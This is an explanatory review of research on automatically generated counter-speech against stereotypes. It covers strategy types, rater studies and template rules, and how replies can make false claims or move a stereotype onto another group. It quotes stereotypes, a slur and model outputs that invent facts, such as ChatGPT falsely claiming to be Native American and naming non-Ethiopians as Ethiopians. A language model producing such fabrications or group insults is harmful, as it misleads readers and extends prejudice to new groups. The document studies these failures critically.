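# Automatic counter-speech that makes false claims or passes a stereotype on to another group

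## How a reply to a stereotype can do harm of its own

Counter-speech opposes hateful or prejudiced speech by replying to it instead of removing it. Charities and social media users write such replies by hand, and since about 2019 researchers in natural language processing have built programs to write them. Some of these programs respond to stereotypes, which are usually milder than outright hate speech. The program takes a stereotype such as "women are bad at science" and produces a counter-statement, a short reply that challenges it. But the reply can also do harm if it contains an invented fact or defends one group by stereotyping another.

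In *What Makes a Good Counter-Stereotype?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for one-sentence, tweet-style replies to 18 stereotypes common in North America, including the stereotype that Native Americans are alcoholics. When asked for a humorous reply to that one, ChatGPT wrote, "Just because I'm Native American doesn't mean I have a drinking problem", and went on to joke about fermented berries. ChatGPT is not Native American, and the researchers concluded that it should not claim membership of any human group. When asked for other groups with the same trait, ChatGPT called the stereotype unfair because "many other ethnic and cultural groups also struggle with alcoholism". A North American reader will probably take that to mean other minorities, so the reply extends the stereotype to them.

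It is also easy to produce a harmless reply that leaves the stereotype unchallenged. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, built a system that offered the sentence "All groups of people deserve tolerance" for every stereotype. The sentence accuses nobody, but someone who believes that Native Americans drink too much can agree with it and still believe that.

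This delicate job is given to programs mostly because of the volume of hateful content. Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, consider it infeasible for people alone to answer such content at its present scale, and Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, describe writing replies by hand as slow and laborious. The work is also unpleasant. Because reading hateful posts may affect a person's well-being, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, accepted only volunteers as annotators and told them of the risks beforehand.

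Deletion is a poor alternative to counter-speech. Platforms can usually remove hate speech under their terms of service, but stereotypes are more likely to stay visible, as Nejadgholi, Fraser and colleagues (2024) note in *Challenging Negative Gender Stereotypes*, and the people who post them often mean no offence. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025), in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, think that censoring stereotypes may be undesirable as well as infeasible, since it threatens freedom of speech. Counter-speech restricts nobody, an advantage that *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) also emphasises. Leaving the post unanswered does harm too. Fraser and colleagues list distress among members of the group concerned and the spread of the stereotype to bystanders who see it often.

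Automation saves less labour than one might expect if people supervise it properly. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, spent about five person-months collecting guidelines, documents and hateful claims before their model wrote anything. Twenty-three professionals then revised the model's 324 replies. Sending replies without review saves the most labour, but it also lets bad ones through.

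### The parts of a stereotype

Damo and colleagues gave their annotators three conditions for a stereotype: the post has an identifiable target group, it assigns that group an attribute, and it generalises the attribute beyond an individual. "Scots are drunkards", the example Allaway and colleagues use, meets all three conditions, while "My neighbour is a drunkard" fails the last.

They divide such a sentence into a group ("Scots"), a relation ("are") and a quality ("drunkards"). Mun and colleagues write the same form as a formula:

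GROUP + relation + QUALITY

The relation is typically "are" or a verb expressing inability, such as "can't". The quality is usually unflattering, though "Asian students are good at math" also fits the formula.

Many posts imply a stereotype without stating it. Allaway and colleagues used 227 posts, each paired with the stereotype it implies, and kept a pair only if at least two of three people had written down the stereotype in exactly the same words. One post is a joke about who in London does not work, and the stereotype behind it is "Black people don't work". Their program needs this plain sentence because it makes replies by changing parts of it. For example, it can substitute another group or deny that the stereotype is true of some members of the target group.

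A sentence like "Scots are drunkards" is a generic, a general claim without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Generic Generalizations*, "most ravens are black" answers the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does not. Since a generic doesn't specify a number, people can continue to accept it despite many exceptions. They accept that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although very few mosquitoes do. Leslie (2017), in *The Original Sin of Cognition*, argues that such generics about dangerous or appalling properties help explain a class of prejudiced beliefs. A few violent or drunken individuals can be enough to sustain a belief about millions of people.

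Many stereotypes rest on essentialism, the belief that members of a group are alike because of some shared inner nature. Damo and colleagues distinguish this from how broadly a claim applies. Their annotators sorted the stereotypes in a set of English hate-speech posts and classed 339 as statistical or generic, 89 as essentialist (the trait appears as inherent, biological or fixed) and 47 as universal (no exceptions allowed). A single counterexample therefore does not refute most of these stereotypes.

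The three-part formula leaves out this information, which seems to matter. Damo and colleagues gave language models either the hateful post alone, the post with its stereotype written out in the three-part form, or the post with the annotators' labels for reach and type of trait. Three raters scored one model's replies to 25 English posts on a five-point scale. The average was 3.89 for the post alone, 3.64 with the written-out stereotype and 4.53 with the labels. The sample is small, and one of the six scales behind the average, "factuality", measures how many specific facts a reply contains, whether or not they are true, so a reply with a higher score may still contain invented facts.

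*Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, by Saul, questions the widespread view that generics, which describe a group without a quantifier such as "many" or "all", play a special role in passing on racist and sexist beliefs. The dispute matters little for automatic replies, because "Many Scots are drunkards" insults the same people as "Scots are drunkards", and a program can make the same mistakes in answering either.

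### Two suggestions in one sentence

According to Allaway and colleagues, "Scots are drunkards" suggests two things. The first is that all Scots are drunkards, or at least are disposed to become drunkards. The second is that Scots are distinctly more likely to be drunkards than other people, such as the English.

A reply can attack either the suggestion that all Scots are drunkards or the comparison with other groups. It can counter the suggestion with exceptions, such as the actor Ewan McGregor or Scottish babies. Or it can point out that Americans, or lots of people, can also be drunkards. This second reply denies only that drinking sets Scots apart, and leaves open how much they drink.

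The choice of reply largely determines what can go wrong. To show that not all Scots drink, the program has to cite real Scots who don't and describe them correctly, so it risks factual errors. Showing that drinking is not peculiar to Scots requires almost no facts, but the program extends the insult to any other group it names. It can avoid naming another group only by talking about people in general.

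### The 2023 warning and three kinds of failure

Allaway and colleagues warned that automatic construction of counter-statements "has the potential to produce false statements and further harmful generalizations". They gave the example of a counter-statement that could "generalize a harmful stereotype to another marginalized group".

The paper's ethics section raises this as a risk, without giving figures. It also warns that someone could use the system to flood a site with millions of counter-statements, and that the original post stays up and may continue to cause harm. In the paper's experiments, crowdworkers chose the replies they found most effective. They could also mark a reply as incorrect, which gives a rough measure of false statements, but nobody counted replies that harmed another marginalised group. The system's design worked against such harm, because its alternative group was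 the one the researchers perceived as the oppressor, such as men when the stereotype was about women.

Mun and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, also warned that replies could contain false information about social groups. Fraser and colleagues feared a "vicious cycle" in which replies spread new stereotypes while denouncing old ones.

A reply to a stereotype can fail in three ways, and a check for one will not catch the others. It can make a false claim. It can attach the trait to a newly named group, meaning any group other than the target group. Or it can leave the stereotype's premise unchallenged, so that a believer can agree with the whole reply and still hold the stereotype.

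Automatic counter-speech can make crude false claims. To counter the stereotype that Ethiopians are dirty, Allaway and colleagues' system gave Kenyan marathon runners, Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as examples of Ethiopians who are not dirty. None of them is Ethiopian. Anyone can look this up, and in principle a program could too.

Attaching the trait to another group is harder to catch, because the reply may well be true. The same system answered "Women are sex objects" with "Men can also be sex objects". The word "can" makes such a sentence nearly impossible to refute, since a single case makes it true. "Americans can also be drunkards" would pass a fact-check, and so would the same sentence about the Irish, who have long been stereotyped that way.

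Statistics can have this effect too. When Nejadgholi and colleagues had ChatGPT counter "Men don't care for others", it cited a finding, which it attributed to DoSomething.org, that men are more likely than women to give to charity and to volunteer. Even if the finding is real, the reply casts women as the less generous sex, and the researchers thought readers may find replies of this type needlessly confrontational or belittling. Kiritchenko and colleagues used a similar reply in their experiment, that women have fewer accidents and traffic violations than men. They did not check whether this was true, and even if it is, the reply moves the stereotype of the bad driver from women to men.

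A true reply can also leave a stereotype's premise unchallenged. Nejadgholi and colleagues take an example from research with four-year-olds, "Girls can be good at math too", a common answer to "Boys are good at math". It disputes the point about mathematics but not the essentialist belief that gender is a meaningful way to sort people, and it may even strengthen that belief. Some of the replies that Fraser and colleagues collected don't address the stereotype at all. ChatGPT answered "Muslim women wear hijab" with a list of admirable qualities unrelated to hijab. It answered "Men should never cry" with the claim that men cry between 6 and 17 times a year, which someone could accept while still believing that men shouldn't cry.

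Replies that praise the stereotyped group can also do harm. In the study by Nejadgholi and colleagues, one ChatGPT reply described women as capable leaders "who can handle their emotions without shedding a tear". Most participants who rated it thought it could offend someone. The researchers think this is because the reply treats tears as a sign of weakness, which is much of what was wrong with the stereotype.

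Replies can miss the point by denouncing a post only in vague terms, which Martone and colleagues describe as a known weakness of language models. Mun and colleagues measured how often replies contain general denunciation. In one collection of hateful posts, it appeared in 96.9% of the replies by GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, and in 48.3% of the collection's own replies, which people and machines had written together. The exact gap is uncertain because GPT-4 also did the labelling, and its labels for denunciation agreed only weakly with those of experts. A reply that contains denunciation can also have other content, since GPT-4 combined about four approaches per reply on average.

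Checks for truth and offensiveness will not catch every harmful reply. In the experiment by Kiritchenko and colleagues, one reply to the stereotype that women are bad at science objected to the idea that "all individuals who struggle with science are inherently bad at it", whatever their gender. This defends people who struggle with science but does not deny that women are among them. Crowdworkers had earlier judged the reply both inoffensive and plausible.

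## Choosing how to answer the stereotype

### Stating what the post implies

A program that answers a stereotype must first identify the stereotype in the post. Allaway and colleagues give the example of a post that reads "I speak English, I don't speak libt\*rd". The post implies that liberals are stupid, and replying that "libt\*rd" is not a real language would not challenge that belief. For the same reason, they doubt the value of humour, claiming a connection to the target group and pointing out contradictions, all of which are common in replies to hate speech.

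In 2023, language models were already good at identifying the stereotype in a hateful post if the post was blunt. Mun and colleagues had GPT-4 read hateful posts and the titles of forum threads, then name the target group and the stereotype. Three experts judged 98.5% of the stereotypes correct. However, some of these texts nearly state the stereotype outright, such as the thread title "Gay men are incapable of a committed loving, monogamous relationship".

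Damo and colleagues go further and label how far the claim reaches and what kind of trait it assigns. Three native speakers per language read the same 496 hateful posts, in English or in Spanish or Italian translation. For reach, they chose between *universal*, *majority* (the large class of statistical and generic claims) and *essentialist*. For the trait, they chose from six categories and could pick several if these were equally prominent. In English, the most frequent was existential or cultural threat (172 posts), followed by biological or physical discredit (117), moral or criminal threat (113), intellectual inferiority (88), economic drain (75) and cultural backwardness (24).

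Both labels affect the choice of reply. One teetotal Scot refutes "Every Scot is a drunkard", but a comparison with other countries would be more relevant to the generic "Scots are drunkards". If the claim is that Scots are born drunkards, a reply about history or social conditions addresses the supposed cause. The type of trait determines what the reply should be about. Crime figures may help against the claim that migrants are criminals, but they are irrelevant to the claim that migrants are backward.

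The annotators agreed more on these labels than on whether there was a stereotype at all. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the English annotators scored 0.92 for reach and 0.85 for type of trait, but only 0.54 for the presence of a stereotype. Annotators judged the hate to be implicit in 41 of the English posts and 167 of the Spanish ones, although the Spanish posts are translations of the English. The language models in the experiments received these human labels. A program on a live site would have to assign its own, and would probably make more mistakes.

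Even an interpretation that people have checked can lead a model off the subject. One post in the collection complains about women who complain of discrimination at work, and remarks that women have been "legalised to work". Damo and colleagues describe the post as a denial of workplace discrimination, but they labelled it with the stereotype "women shouldn't work" and the trait "economic drain". When the model Ministral 3 was given only the post, it replied in English that women still face wage gaps, unequal promotions and harassment, which answers the complaint. When it was also given the stereotype and the labels, it argued at length that working women do not drain the economy, and stated without a source that women reinvest 90% of their earnings in their families and communities. This second reply defends women's right to work, which the post had not clearly attacked. It also describes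 women as now free to participate "without systemic barriers", which is roughly what the post claimed. Language models acting as judges still scored it higher than the first reply.

The label "moral or criminal threat" had a similar effect on a reply to a post that insults women who want abortions. Ministral 3 generated the claim that over 90% of abortions in the United States involve women with no history of criminal behaviour. The post had not mentioned crime, and the figure could make readers wonder about the remaining women. Replies generated without the labels can also harm other groups. With only the post as input, the same model produced a rhetorical question in Spanish about whether men who decide not to have children are also "faggots", which brought a slur against gay men into an argument about women.

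### Ten ways of answering

Once the program has the stereotype, it can choose among several kinds of reply. In the table below, the first six examples answer "Women are shallow" and follow the patterns of Mun and colleagues and of Allaway and colleagues. The last four answer "Women are natural caretakers" and are shortened from ChatGPT replies that Fraser and colleagues collected. The risks are inferred from what each kind of reply has to contain, not measured.

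| Way of answering | Example | Risk of a false claim | Risk to other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct exception:** names members or subgroups of the target group who lack the trait | Many women are profound, including women philosophers and scientists | High for named people, who may not belong to the group or may have the trait; lower for broad subgroups | Low |
| **Broadening exception:** says that another group, or people in it, can also have the trait | Many men can also be shallow | Low, since a few cases make it true | High, since the trait passes to the group named |
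| **Broadening universal:** says that people in general can have the trait | Lots of people can be shallow | Low | Low, since it names no group |
| **Other qualities of the group** | Many women are intelligent and profound | Low, since the praise is general | Low, unless the praise implies a comparison |
| **Outside causes:** explains the stereotype by history or circumstances | Sexism and inequality have kept this false stereotype alive | Moderate, since a claim about causes needs evidence | Moderate, since it may blame another group |
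| **Denouncing** | This is an inaccurate and hurtful generalisation about women | Low | Low |
| **Counter-fact:** offers a statistic or research finding | 27% of women give unpaid care to relatives, against 31% of men | High, since a model can invent the figure | Moderate, since a comparison can make another group look worse |
| **Warning of consequences** | People may expect women to take on every caring task | Low to moderate, since it predicts a harm | Low |
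| **Question** | What about women who don't want to be caretakers, and men who do? | Low, since it asserts little | Low, unless the question contains a comparison |
| **Humour** | A joke about women failing to assemble IKEA furniture | Low, since few readers take a joke as a report | High, since the joke may rest on a further stereotype |

Fraser and colleagues themselves judged the example of a counter-fact implausible. The joke about furniture shows that a reply can also give the target group a new bad trait in place of the old one.

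Replies that cite outside causes need particular care, because Mun and colleagues' definition covers two kinds. One explains why people came to believe the stereotype, as in the table. The other explains why the group has the trait, for example by saying that a group commits more crime because it is poor. The second kind may make readers less inclined to see the trait as inborn, but it accepts that the group has it.

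Fraser and colleagues also tested empathizing with the speaker and inviting the speaker to imagine belonging to the target group. They noticed that ChatGPT rarely used empathy on its own. For example, it would express understanding for the belief that men are stronger than women, then add that strength comes in many forms. A program could add an empathetic opening to most of the replies in the table.

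### What raters preferred in 2023

Three studies from 2023 asked people which replies work best, and the answers differ.

Allaway and colleagues used 227 pairs of a post and a stereotype. The pairs covered 25 groups, but 126 of them were about Black people or women. For each stereotype, their system offered five replies: a direct exception with named individuals, a direct exception with subgroups, a broadening exception, a broadening universal, and the fixed sentence about tolerance. Crowdworkers, acting as content moderators or fact-checkers, picked the most effective reply and the second most effective. Some saw only the post, some only the stereotype, and some both. Three workers judged each item in each setting.

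Broadening universals were the most popular first and second choice. The next most popular first choice was the tolerance sentence, and the next most popular second choice was broadening exceptions. Direct exceptions did worst, perhaps partly because workers marked a high proportion of them as incorrect, compared with 7% of the broadening exceptions, but leaving out the incorrect replies did not change the order. Allaway and colleagues point to psychological research by Kunda and Oleson (1995), according to which people treat individuals who don't fit a stereotype as special cases and keep the stereotype.

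When the stereotype was plainly visible, more workers ranked the broadening universal first and fewer chose the tolerance sentence, while broadening exceptions became much more popular as a second choice. Workers who said they agreed with the statement leaned further towards universals and away from both direct exceptions and tolerance. This matters because people who hold the stereotype are among those a reply should reach. But the workers were mostly white and mostly male, and the researchers considered the study exploratory and ran no statistical tests.

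The 7% figure is a poor measure of harm to other groups, since a correct statement can still harm them. The system's broadening exceptions were popular, but the system named only groups that the researchers saw as dominant, so a reply that names another minority may not be as popular.

Mun and colleagues wrote the counter-statements themselves to keep machine-generated text out of the comparison. They chose one common stereotype for each of ten groups and wrote six counter-statements to each stereotype, 60 in all. Participants saw the post, the stereotype and the six counter-statements in random order, and chose the two they found most convincing. Of 110 participants, 95 passed the checks for attention and valid answers.

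Counting first and second choices together, participants most often chose statements about other qualities of the group, followed by broadening, counterexamples (direct exceptions) and outside causes. They chose statements about alternate groups (broadening exceptions) only half as often as statements about other qualities. Broadening was the most frequent first choice and denouncing the least frequent. Choices differed greatly between stereotypes, though. For example, nobody chose the broadening statement against the stereotype about feminists.

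They then looked for the same six approaches in real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Readers award a "delta" to a comment that shifts their view. Among 5,191 comments, broadening appeared in 68.8% of those with a delta and 64.1% of those without, while denouncing appeared in 32.6% of those with a delta and 36.1% of those without. These gaps are statistically significant but small, and they depend on labels from GPT-4. When tested against 200 examples labelled by experts, GPT-4 had an F1 score of only 0.52 for broadening and 0.46 for denouncing, where 1 is perfect. The average comment also used more than three approaches at once, so any one of them may have had little effect on whether it earned a delta.

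When GPT-4 answered the forum posts without instructions on which approach to use, it denounced in 55.6% of its answers, compared with 32.6% of comments that had earned a delta. It gave counterexamples in 31.5% of its answers, compared with 43.6% of those comments. Alpaca, a smaller open model, gave even fewer counterexamples (11.4%) but denounced about as often as people did, so heavy denouncing was a tendency of GPT-4, not of language models in general. In the collection of hateful posts, where GPT-4 denounced in nearly every reply, the human-edited replies also denounced more than the forum comments did, so people seem to denounce more when the post is openly hostile.

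Fraser and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answer each of their 18 stereotypes using each of 11 strategies, which gave 198 replies. The four researchers, all women, rated the replies themselves. They first discarded any that did not use the requested strategy, might offend someone or seemed bogus. Then they scored the rest from the viewpoint of a bystander on social media, giving 1 to one of the best possible replies, 0 to an acceptable one and −1 to a bad one.

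The raters preferred warnings of consequences, empathy and denouncing. Counter-facts, questions, broadening universals and perspective-taking scored slightly positive, while broadening exceptions and praise for the group's other qualities scored slightly negative. Counterexamples and humour did poorly. The raters saw one or two people who don't fit a stereotype as exceptions that confirmed it, and many of the jokes weren't funny or made no sense.

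The scores also depended on the stereotype. Broadening exceptions did much worse against unflattering stereotypes, because it sounds rude to say that another group is greedy or violent too. Questions worked better against stereotypes about how people *should* behave. A statistic cannot refute "Women should be nice", but one can ask why women should put being nice before standing up for themselves. The researchers were surprised that counter-facts scored higher when the stereotype had some statistical basis. One counter-fact from ChatGPT, that less than 0.1% of Muslims had been involved in terrorism, did extremely badly. It had passed the plausibility check because it said "less than", but the raters feared that it vastly overstated the true share.

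The researchers concluded that ChatGPT should not automatically write humour, counter-facts, counterexamples or broadening exceptions. They considered how ChatGPT performed as well as how each strategy scored. Counter-facts had a slightly positive score, but about 40% of the facts ChatGPT offered were wrong or impossible to verify. Over a third of the humorous replies might have offended someone, and ChatGPT mostly failed to produce broadening exceptions. Praise for other qualities scored below zero but is not on the list, because it is weak but not especially dangerous.

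### Why the rankings conflict

Denouncing was among the best strategies in Fraser and colleagues' study, but it was the least popular first choice in Mun and colleagues' study. Direct exceptions ranked last in Allaway and colleagues' study and third out of six in Mun and colleagues' study. Several differences between the studies could explain these conflicting results.

Raters played different roles in the three studies. In one, four researchers who study stereotypes imagined a bystander's reaction, assuming that they themselves did not hold the stereotypes. The crowdworkers in the other two acted as moderators, and some of them agreed with what they were moderating. In the study by Allaway and colleagues, the workers who agreed had different preferences from the rest. A denunciation may well appeal more to someone who already rejects the stereotype.

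The replies also differed in quality. Direct exceptions are easy to get wrong, and Allaway and colleagues used GPT-3, an early language model, to supply the names. Its prompt contained a sample list of men that included Ryan Reynolds, which may be why it listed him as an Ethiopian. Mun and colleagues wrote their own counterexamples and kept to safe subgroups such as women scientists. But factual errors can't fully explain why direct exceptions were unpopular, because they stayed unpopular in the earlier study even when only those judged correct were counted. A list of three celebrities may be a weaker argument than a sentence about a profession.

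Studies use similar names for different kinds of reply. Allaway and colleagues' denouncing reply is the fixed tolerance sentence, while Mun and colleagues' calls a particular stereotype inaccurate and hurtful. Fraser and colleagues quote as a good example a ChatGPT denunciation that is close to a counter-fact, since it said that research had repeatedly debunked the stereotype that Black people are less intelligent. "Broadening" varies as well. Allaway and colleagues wrote that lots of people can have the trait, whereas Mun and colleagues also stressed how much women differ from one another.

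Finally, raters did not always see the stereotype. A reply about "lots of people" makes little sense to a reader who has missed the point of the joke, while a call for tolerance fits almost any post. Mun and colleagues always spelled the stereotype out, and Fraser and colleagues used the stereotype itself as the post. In one setting, Allaway and colleagues showed the post alone, and the broadening replies had less of an advantage there. That setting is the most realistic of the three designs, because readers on a real site usually see only the post.

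The studies also offered different replies. The two that made participants choose between five or six replies did not include a warning of consequences. All three studies collected opinions about effectiveness, but when Kiritchenko and colleagues later measured readers' bias, perceived effectiveness did not match actual effect.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the error rates in these studies are out of date. The user study by Mun and colleagues is the least dated, because people wrote the replies. Newer work covers models' default behavior and broad types of reply better than it covers the finer distinctions in the table.

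Models may now denounce less than they used to. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, studied 853 offensive comments on news articles, each with a human reply, and had language models answer the same comments. Denouncing made up 12.6% of the strategies in the models' replies and 10.0% in the human ones. The models used a positive tone more often (20.2% against 12.9%) and hostile language less often (6.9% against 16.0%). They also presented facts more often (13.7% against 10.0%), which matters for accuracy. When asked to imagine being the author of the offensive comment, 77.4% of the annotators found the models' replies more persuasive.

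This does not show that the habit Mun and colleagues found has disappeared. They counted every approach in a reply, while the shares here add up to 100%, so the percentages are not comparable. The models tested here, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, were also not especially new. Their replies were less varied than human ones, but became more varied and relevant when the prompt named a strategy and gave examples, or when it included information about the news article. A builder therefore doesn't have to accept a model's default mix of approaches.

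In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot called Civilbot to test replies on bystanders. Each reply was a question or a statement, had a positive or negative tone, and appealed to reason or emotion, which made eight types. Appeals to reason rebutted a falsehood or presented facts, while appeals to emotion denounced the speaker or supported the target group. Each participant chose eight topics and saw one reply of each type. Appeals to reason generally did better, especially in a positive tone. Replies were weakened by strategies that did not suit the context and by Civilbot's shallow reasoning.

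This result agrees with Mun and colleagues about denouncing and counts against Fraser and colleagues' preference for it. The participants opposed hate speech but usually kept silent, so they resemble the bystanders Fraser and colleagues had in mind. But denouncing the speaker is harsher than denouncing the stereotype, and the participants may have disliked the harshness.

None of these newer studies compares direct exceptions with broadening exceptions or universals. The July 2026 paper *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* still describes a limited understanding of which types work under which conditions. It also notes that most systems base their replies mainly on the toxic message and use little of the surrounding conversation or information about the user they are answering. Such a system can't easily determine whether its reader believes the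 stereotype, although Allaway and colleagues' results suggest that this affects which reply works.

### Vague replies and risky ones

Builders have to weigh how safe a reply is against how much it says. A denunciation or a broadening universal contains almost nothing that could be false and need not mention another group. But denouncing was the least popular first choice in the user study by Mun and colleagues, and Fraser and colleagues found some universals too generic. A program can also post nearly the same denunciation or universal under every stereotype, and readers may soon learn to skip it.

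More specific replies say more, so they can go wrong in more ways. Counter-facts and direct exceptions need correct information, and Mun and colleagues point out that good counterexamples and outside causes require up-to-date knowledge of the world. Better models should help with this, but they will not by themselves make a broadening exception harmless.

Fraser and colleagues suggest keeping to general statements if a model cannot produce reliable statistics. That is sensible advice for a builder who cannot check facts, and the broadening universal is then better than a bare denunciation because it at least disputes that the trait is peculiar to the target group. A builder who can check facts has reason to use counter-facts and well-chosen direct exceptions, especially against a stereotype that makes a definite claim. Broadening exceptions are the hardest to justify, because participants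 in the study by Mun and colleagues chose them half as often as praise for the group's other qualities, and such praise insults no other group.

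## Wording a reply that says others have the trait too

A program can write broadening exceptions and broadening universals without a language model, because both only rearrange the words of the stereotype. Allaway and colleagues used GPT-3 to find exceptions within the target group, but built their broadening replies from fixed templates. Anyone can follow the rules by hand and see which step makes a reply harm another group.

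### From the stereotype to the reply

The rules turn "Scots are drunkards" into a reply in four steps:

1. Split the stereotype into the group ("Scots"), the relation ("are") and the quality ("drunkards").
2. Replace the group. A broadening exception needs another group, such as "Americans", and a broadening universal needs "lots of people".
3. Soften the verb, so that the new sentence does not become a stereotype itself.
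4. Add an opening sentence: "Actually, this is a generalization about Scots."

After the opening sentence, the broadening exception continues with "Americans can also be drunkards", and the broadening universal with "Lots of people can be drunkards". Without the third step, the program would reply with another insult, "Americans are drunkards".

How to soften depends on the verb. In the examples below, the new group is already in place.

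| Verb | Softened form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" | "can also be" | "Men are vain" becomes "Men can also be vain" |
| "should" | "should also" | "Men should be nice" becomes "Men should also be nice" |
| Any other verb | "may also" | "Men think they know everything" becomes "Men may also think they know everything" |

Allaway and colleagues did not apply these rules uniformly. Their universals use "can be" without "also", and their universal against "Black people don't work" is "Lots of people don't work". This does little harm, since the sentence names no group and is obviously true.

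The opening sentence shows that the reply is an objection. Without it, "Americans can also be drunkards" could be read as agreeing about the Scots and adding Americans to the list. The objection is mild, though, because a generalisation can be true. Mun and colleagues were firmer, and wrote that a post "implies an inaccurate stereotype because many men can also be shallow". That reasoning is doubtful, since the existence of shallow men shows only that shallowness is not unique to women.

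Some stereotypes don't fit the templates. None of the three softening rules turns "Women can't drive" into a grammatical sentence about men, so someone has to write "Men may also be unable to drive". If a program replaces "Men" with "Women" in "Men are stronger than women", one of the stereotypes that Fraser and colleagues used, it produces "Women can also be stronger than women".

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, had the same difficulty when they swapped groups in stereotypes to test language models for bias. They left out sentences such as "Working women can't be good mothers", where changing "women" to "men" would also require changing "mothers" to "fathers", and sentences in which the attribute does not simply follow the group. In English, 194 of the 304 stereotypes in their source collection remained. A template-based program would probably need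 help with about a third of such a collection.

### What softening does and does not do

A softened reply is nearly impossible to refute because one drunken American is enough to make it true. For the same reason, it gives no information about how common drunkenness is among Americans, so it can't show that Scots drink no more than other people. Readers have to reach that conclusion themselves, and they are likely to wonder why the writer chose Americans. Every country has drunkards, so a writer who mentions only one country usually has a reason. Naming the Irish would suggest even more, given the old stereotype about them. Softening the verb does not remove that suggestion, which comes from the choice of group.

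The word "also" causes another problem. In answer to "Scots are drunkards", the reply "Americans can also be drunkards" implies that Scots can be drunkards too. Literally, this concedes only that some Scots drink too much, which is true, but someone who believes the stereotype may take it as a larger concession. Leaving out "also" doesn't help much, because "Americans can be drunkards" then sounds like a change of subject. A reply about people in general doesn't need the word, since "lots of people" includes Scots.

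The rule for "should" turns "Women should stay at home" into "Men should also stay at home", without softening the claim. The new sentence makes a demand on men in general, so one man who ought to stay at home would not make it true. It also leaves the demand on women in place. This method is therefore a poor match for stereotypes about how people ought to behave.

"May also" can be ambiguous. Allaway and colleagues' system answered "Black people don't work" with "White folks may also not work", which a reader could take to mean that white people are forbidden to work. "Some white people don't work either" would be clearer.

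ChatGPT's reply about Native Americans, that "many other ethnic and cultural groups also struggle with alcoholism", shows what can happen when the wording isn't softened. "Many" counts groups, not people, so the sentence describes each of those groups as struggling with alcoholism, and "also" implies that Native Americans do too. "People of any background can have a drinking problem" would avoid both faults.

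### Which group to name

Allaway and colleagues chose "the perceived oppressing group" as the other group in a broadening exception. If the stereotype is that women are vain, the reply says that men have the trait too. This rule avoids attributing the trait to groups that already suffer from prejudice, provided that each target group has one recognisable oppressor.

Two of the paper's examples don't meet this condition. The example reply about Scots names Americans, who do not oppress Scots. The reply to "Liberals are stupid" is "Conservatives can also be stupid", but the two groups are political rivals and either may be in power. In both cases the researchers seem to have picked a familiar contrast.

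The 25 target groups in their data show how often the rule gives a clear answer. By a rough count, and assuming an American setting, it does so for 11 of them:

- men, for women
- white people, for Black, Asian, Latino and Native American people
- straight people, for gay men and lesbians
- people without the condition, for people with physical disabilities, mental disabilities or mental illness
- people born in the country, for immigrants

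These groups account for 166 of the 227 pairs of a post and a stereotype, mainly because Black people and women are so common in the data. The other 14 groups account for 61 pairs and have several possible oppressors or none. The table lists some of these 14 groups, with possible oppressors suggested by history and politics rather than by the paper.

| Target group | Pairs | Possible oppressing group | Difficulty |
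|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 18 | Christians, Hindus, white people | The answer differs between countries |
| Jews | 16 | Christians, Germans, Russians | Jews have had different persecutors in different places and centuries |
| Liberals | 5 | Conservatives | The reply becomes a party-political insult |
| Ethiopians | 3 | Italians, white people, another people within Ethiopia | The reply may insult another target group |
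| Americans | 2 | No obvious one | The rule gives no answer |
| Christians | 1 | None in North America, several elsewhere | The reply may insult a religious minority |

The rule is especially awkward to apply to one stereotype in the data, that Ethiopians are dirty. Italy occupied Ethiopia from 1936 to 1941, so "Italians can also be dirty" would follow the rule. But people in the United States used to call Italian immigrants dirty, and Italians are also among the 25 target groups. The program could therefore insult a group it defends in other threads. The same could happen with Mexicans and Americans, who are both on the list.

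A clear answer can also cause trouble, because people belong to more than one group. If a post calls women promiscuous, the rule produces "Men can also be promiscuous". Men include gay men, and Mun and colleagues' opening example is the stereotype "gay men are promiscuous". A reader who believes that stereotype may well apply the reply to gay men in particular.

A stereotype can also target a combination of groups. For "Black women are angry", the oppressing group could be white women, Black men or white men. "Black men can also be angry" repeats a stereotype about Black men, while "White women can also be angry" suggests that the anger has to do with being a woman. Lesbians, who are on the list, are a simpler case, since the rule could select either men or straight people.

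Mun and colleagues have a different rule, which is that the other group must differ from the target group on the same characteristic. A reply about women mentions men, not an unrelated group. By extension, a reply about one religion mentions another religion, and the same goes for nationalities. This rule always gives a group to mention, and it keeps the comparison relevant, but it doesn't protect weaker groups. Someone following it could answer "Rich people are greedy" with "Poor people can also be greedy", or answer an insult to Black people with an insult to Latinos.

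A cautious program could name a group only when both rules give the same single group, and otherwise write a universal statement. It would name men in replies about women, and straight people in replies about gay men, but no group in replies about Ethiopians, Jews or liberals. This would still not protect gay men from the reply "Men can also be promiscuous".

### A smaller contrast with the same belief

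Mun and colleagues expect such replies to work because people accept general claims about groups on weak evidence, and a reply can remind them that other groups have the trait more often than they realise. If the reply works as intended, readers come to think worse of the newly named group.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks that 30% of the target group and 10% of another group drink too much. The first reply in the table says that the other group also drinks, and the second gives evidence that the target group drinks less than the reader thought.

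| Invented example | Estimate for the target group | Estimate for the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| After a reply about the other group | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| After evidence about the target group | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

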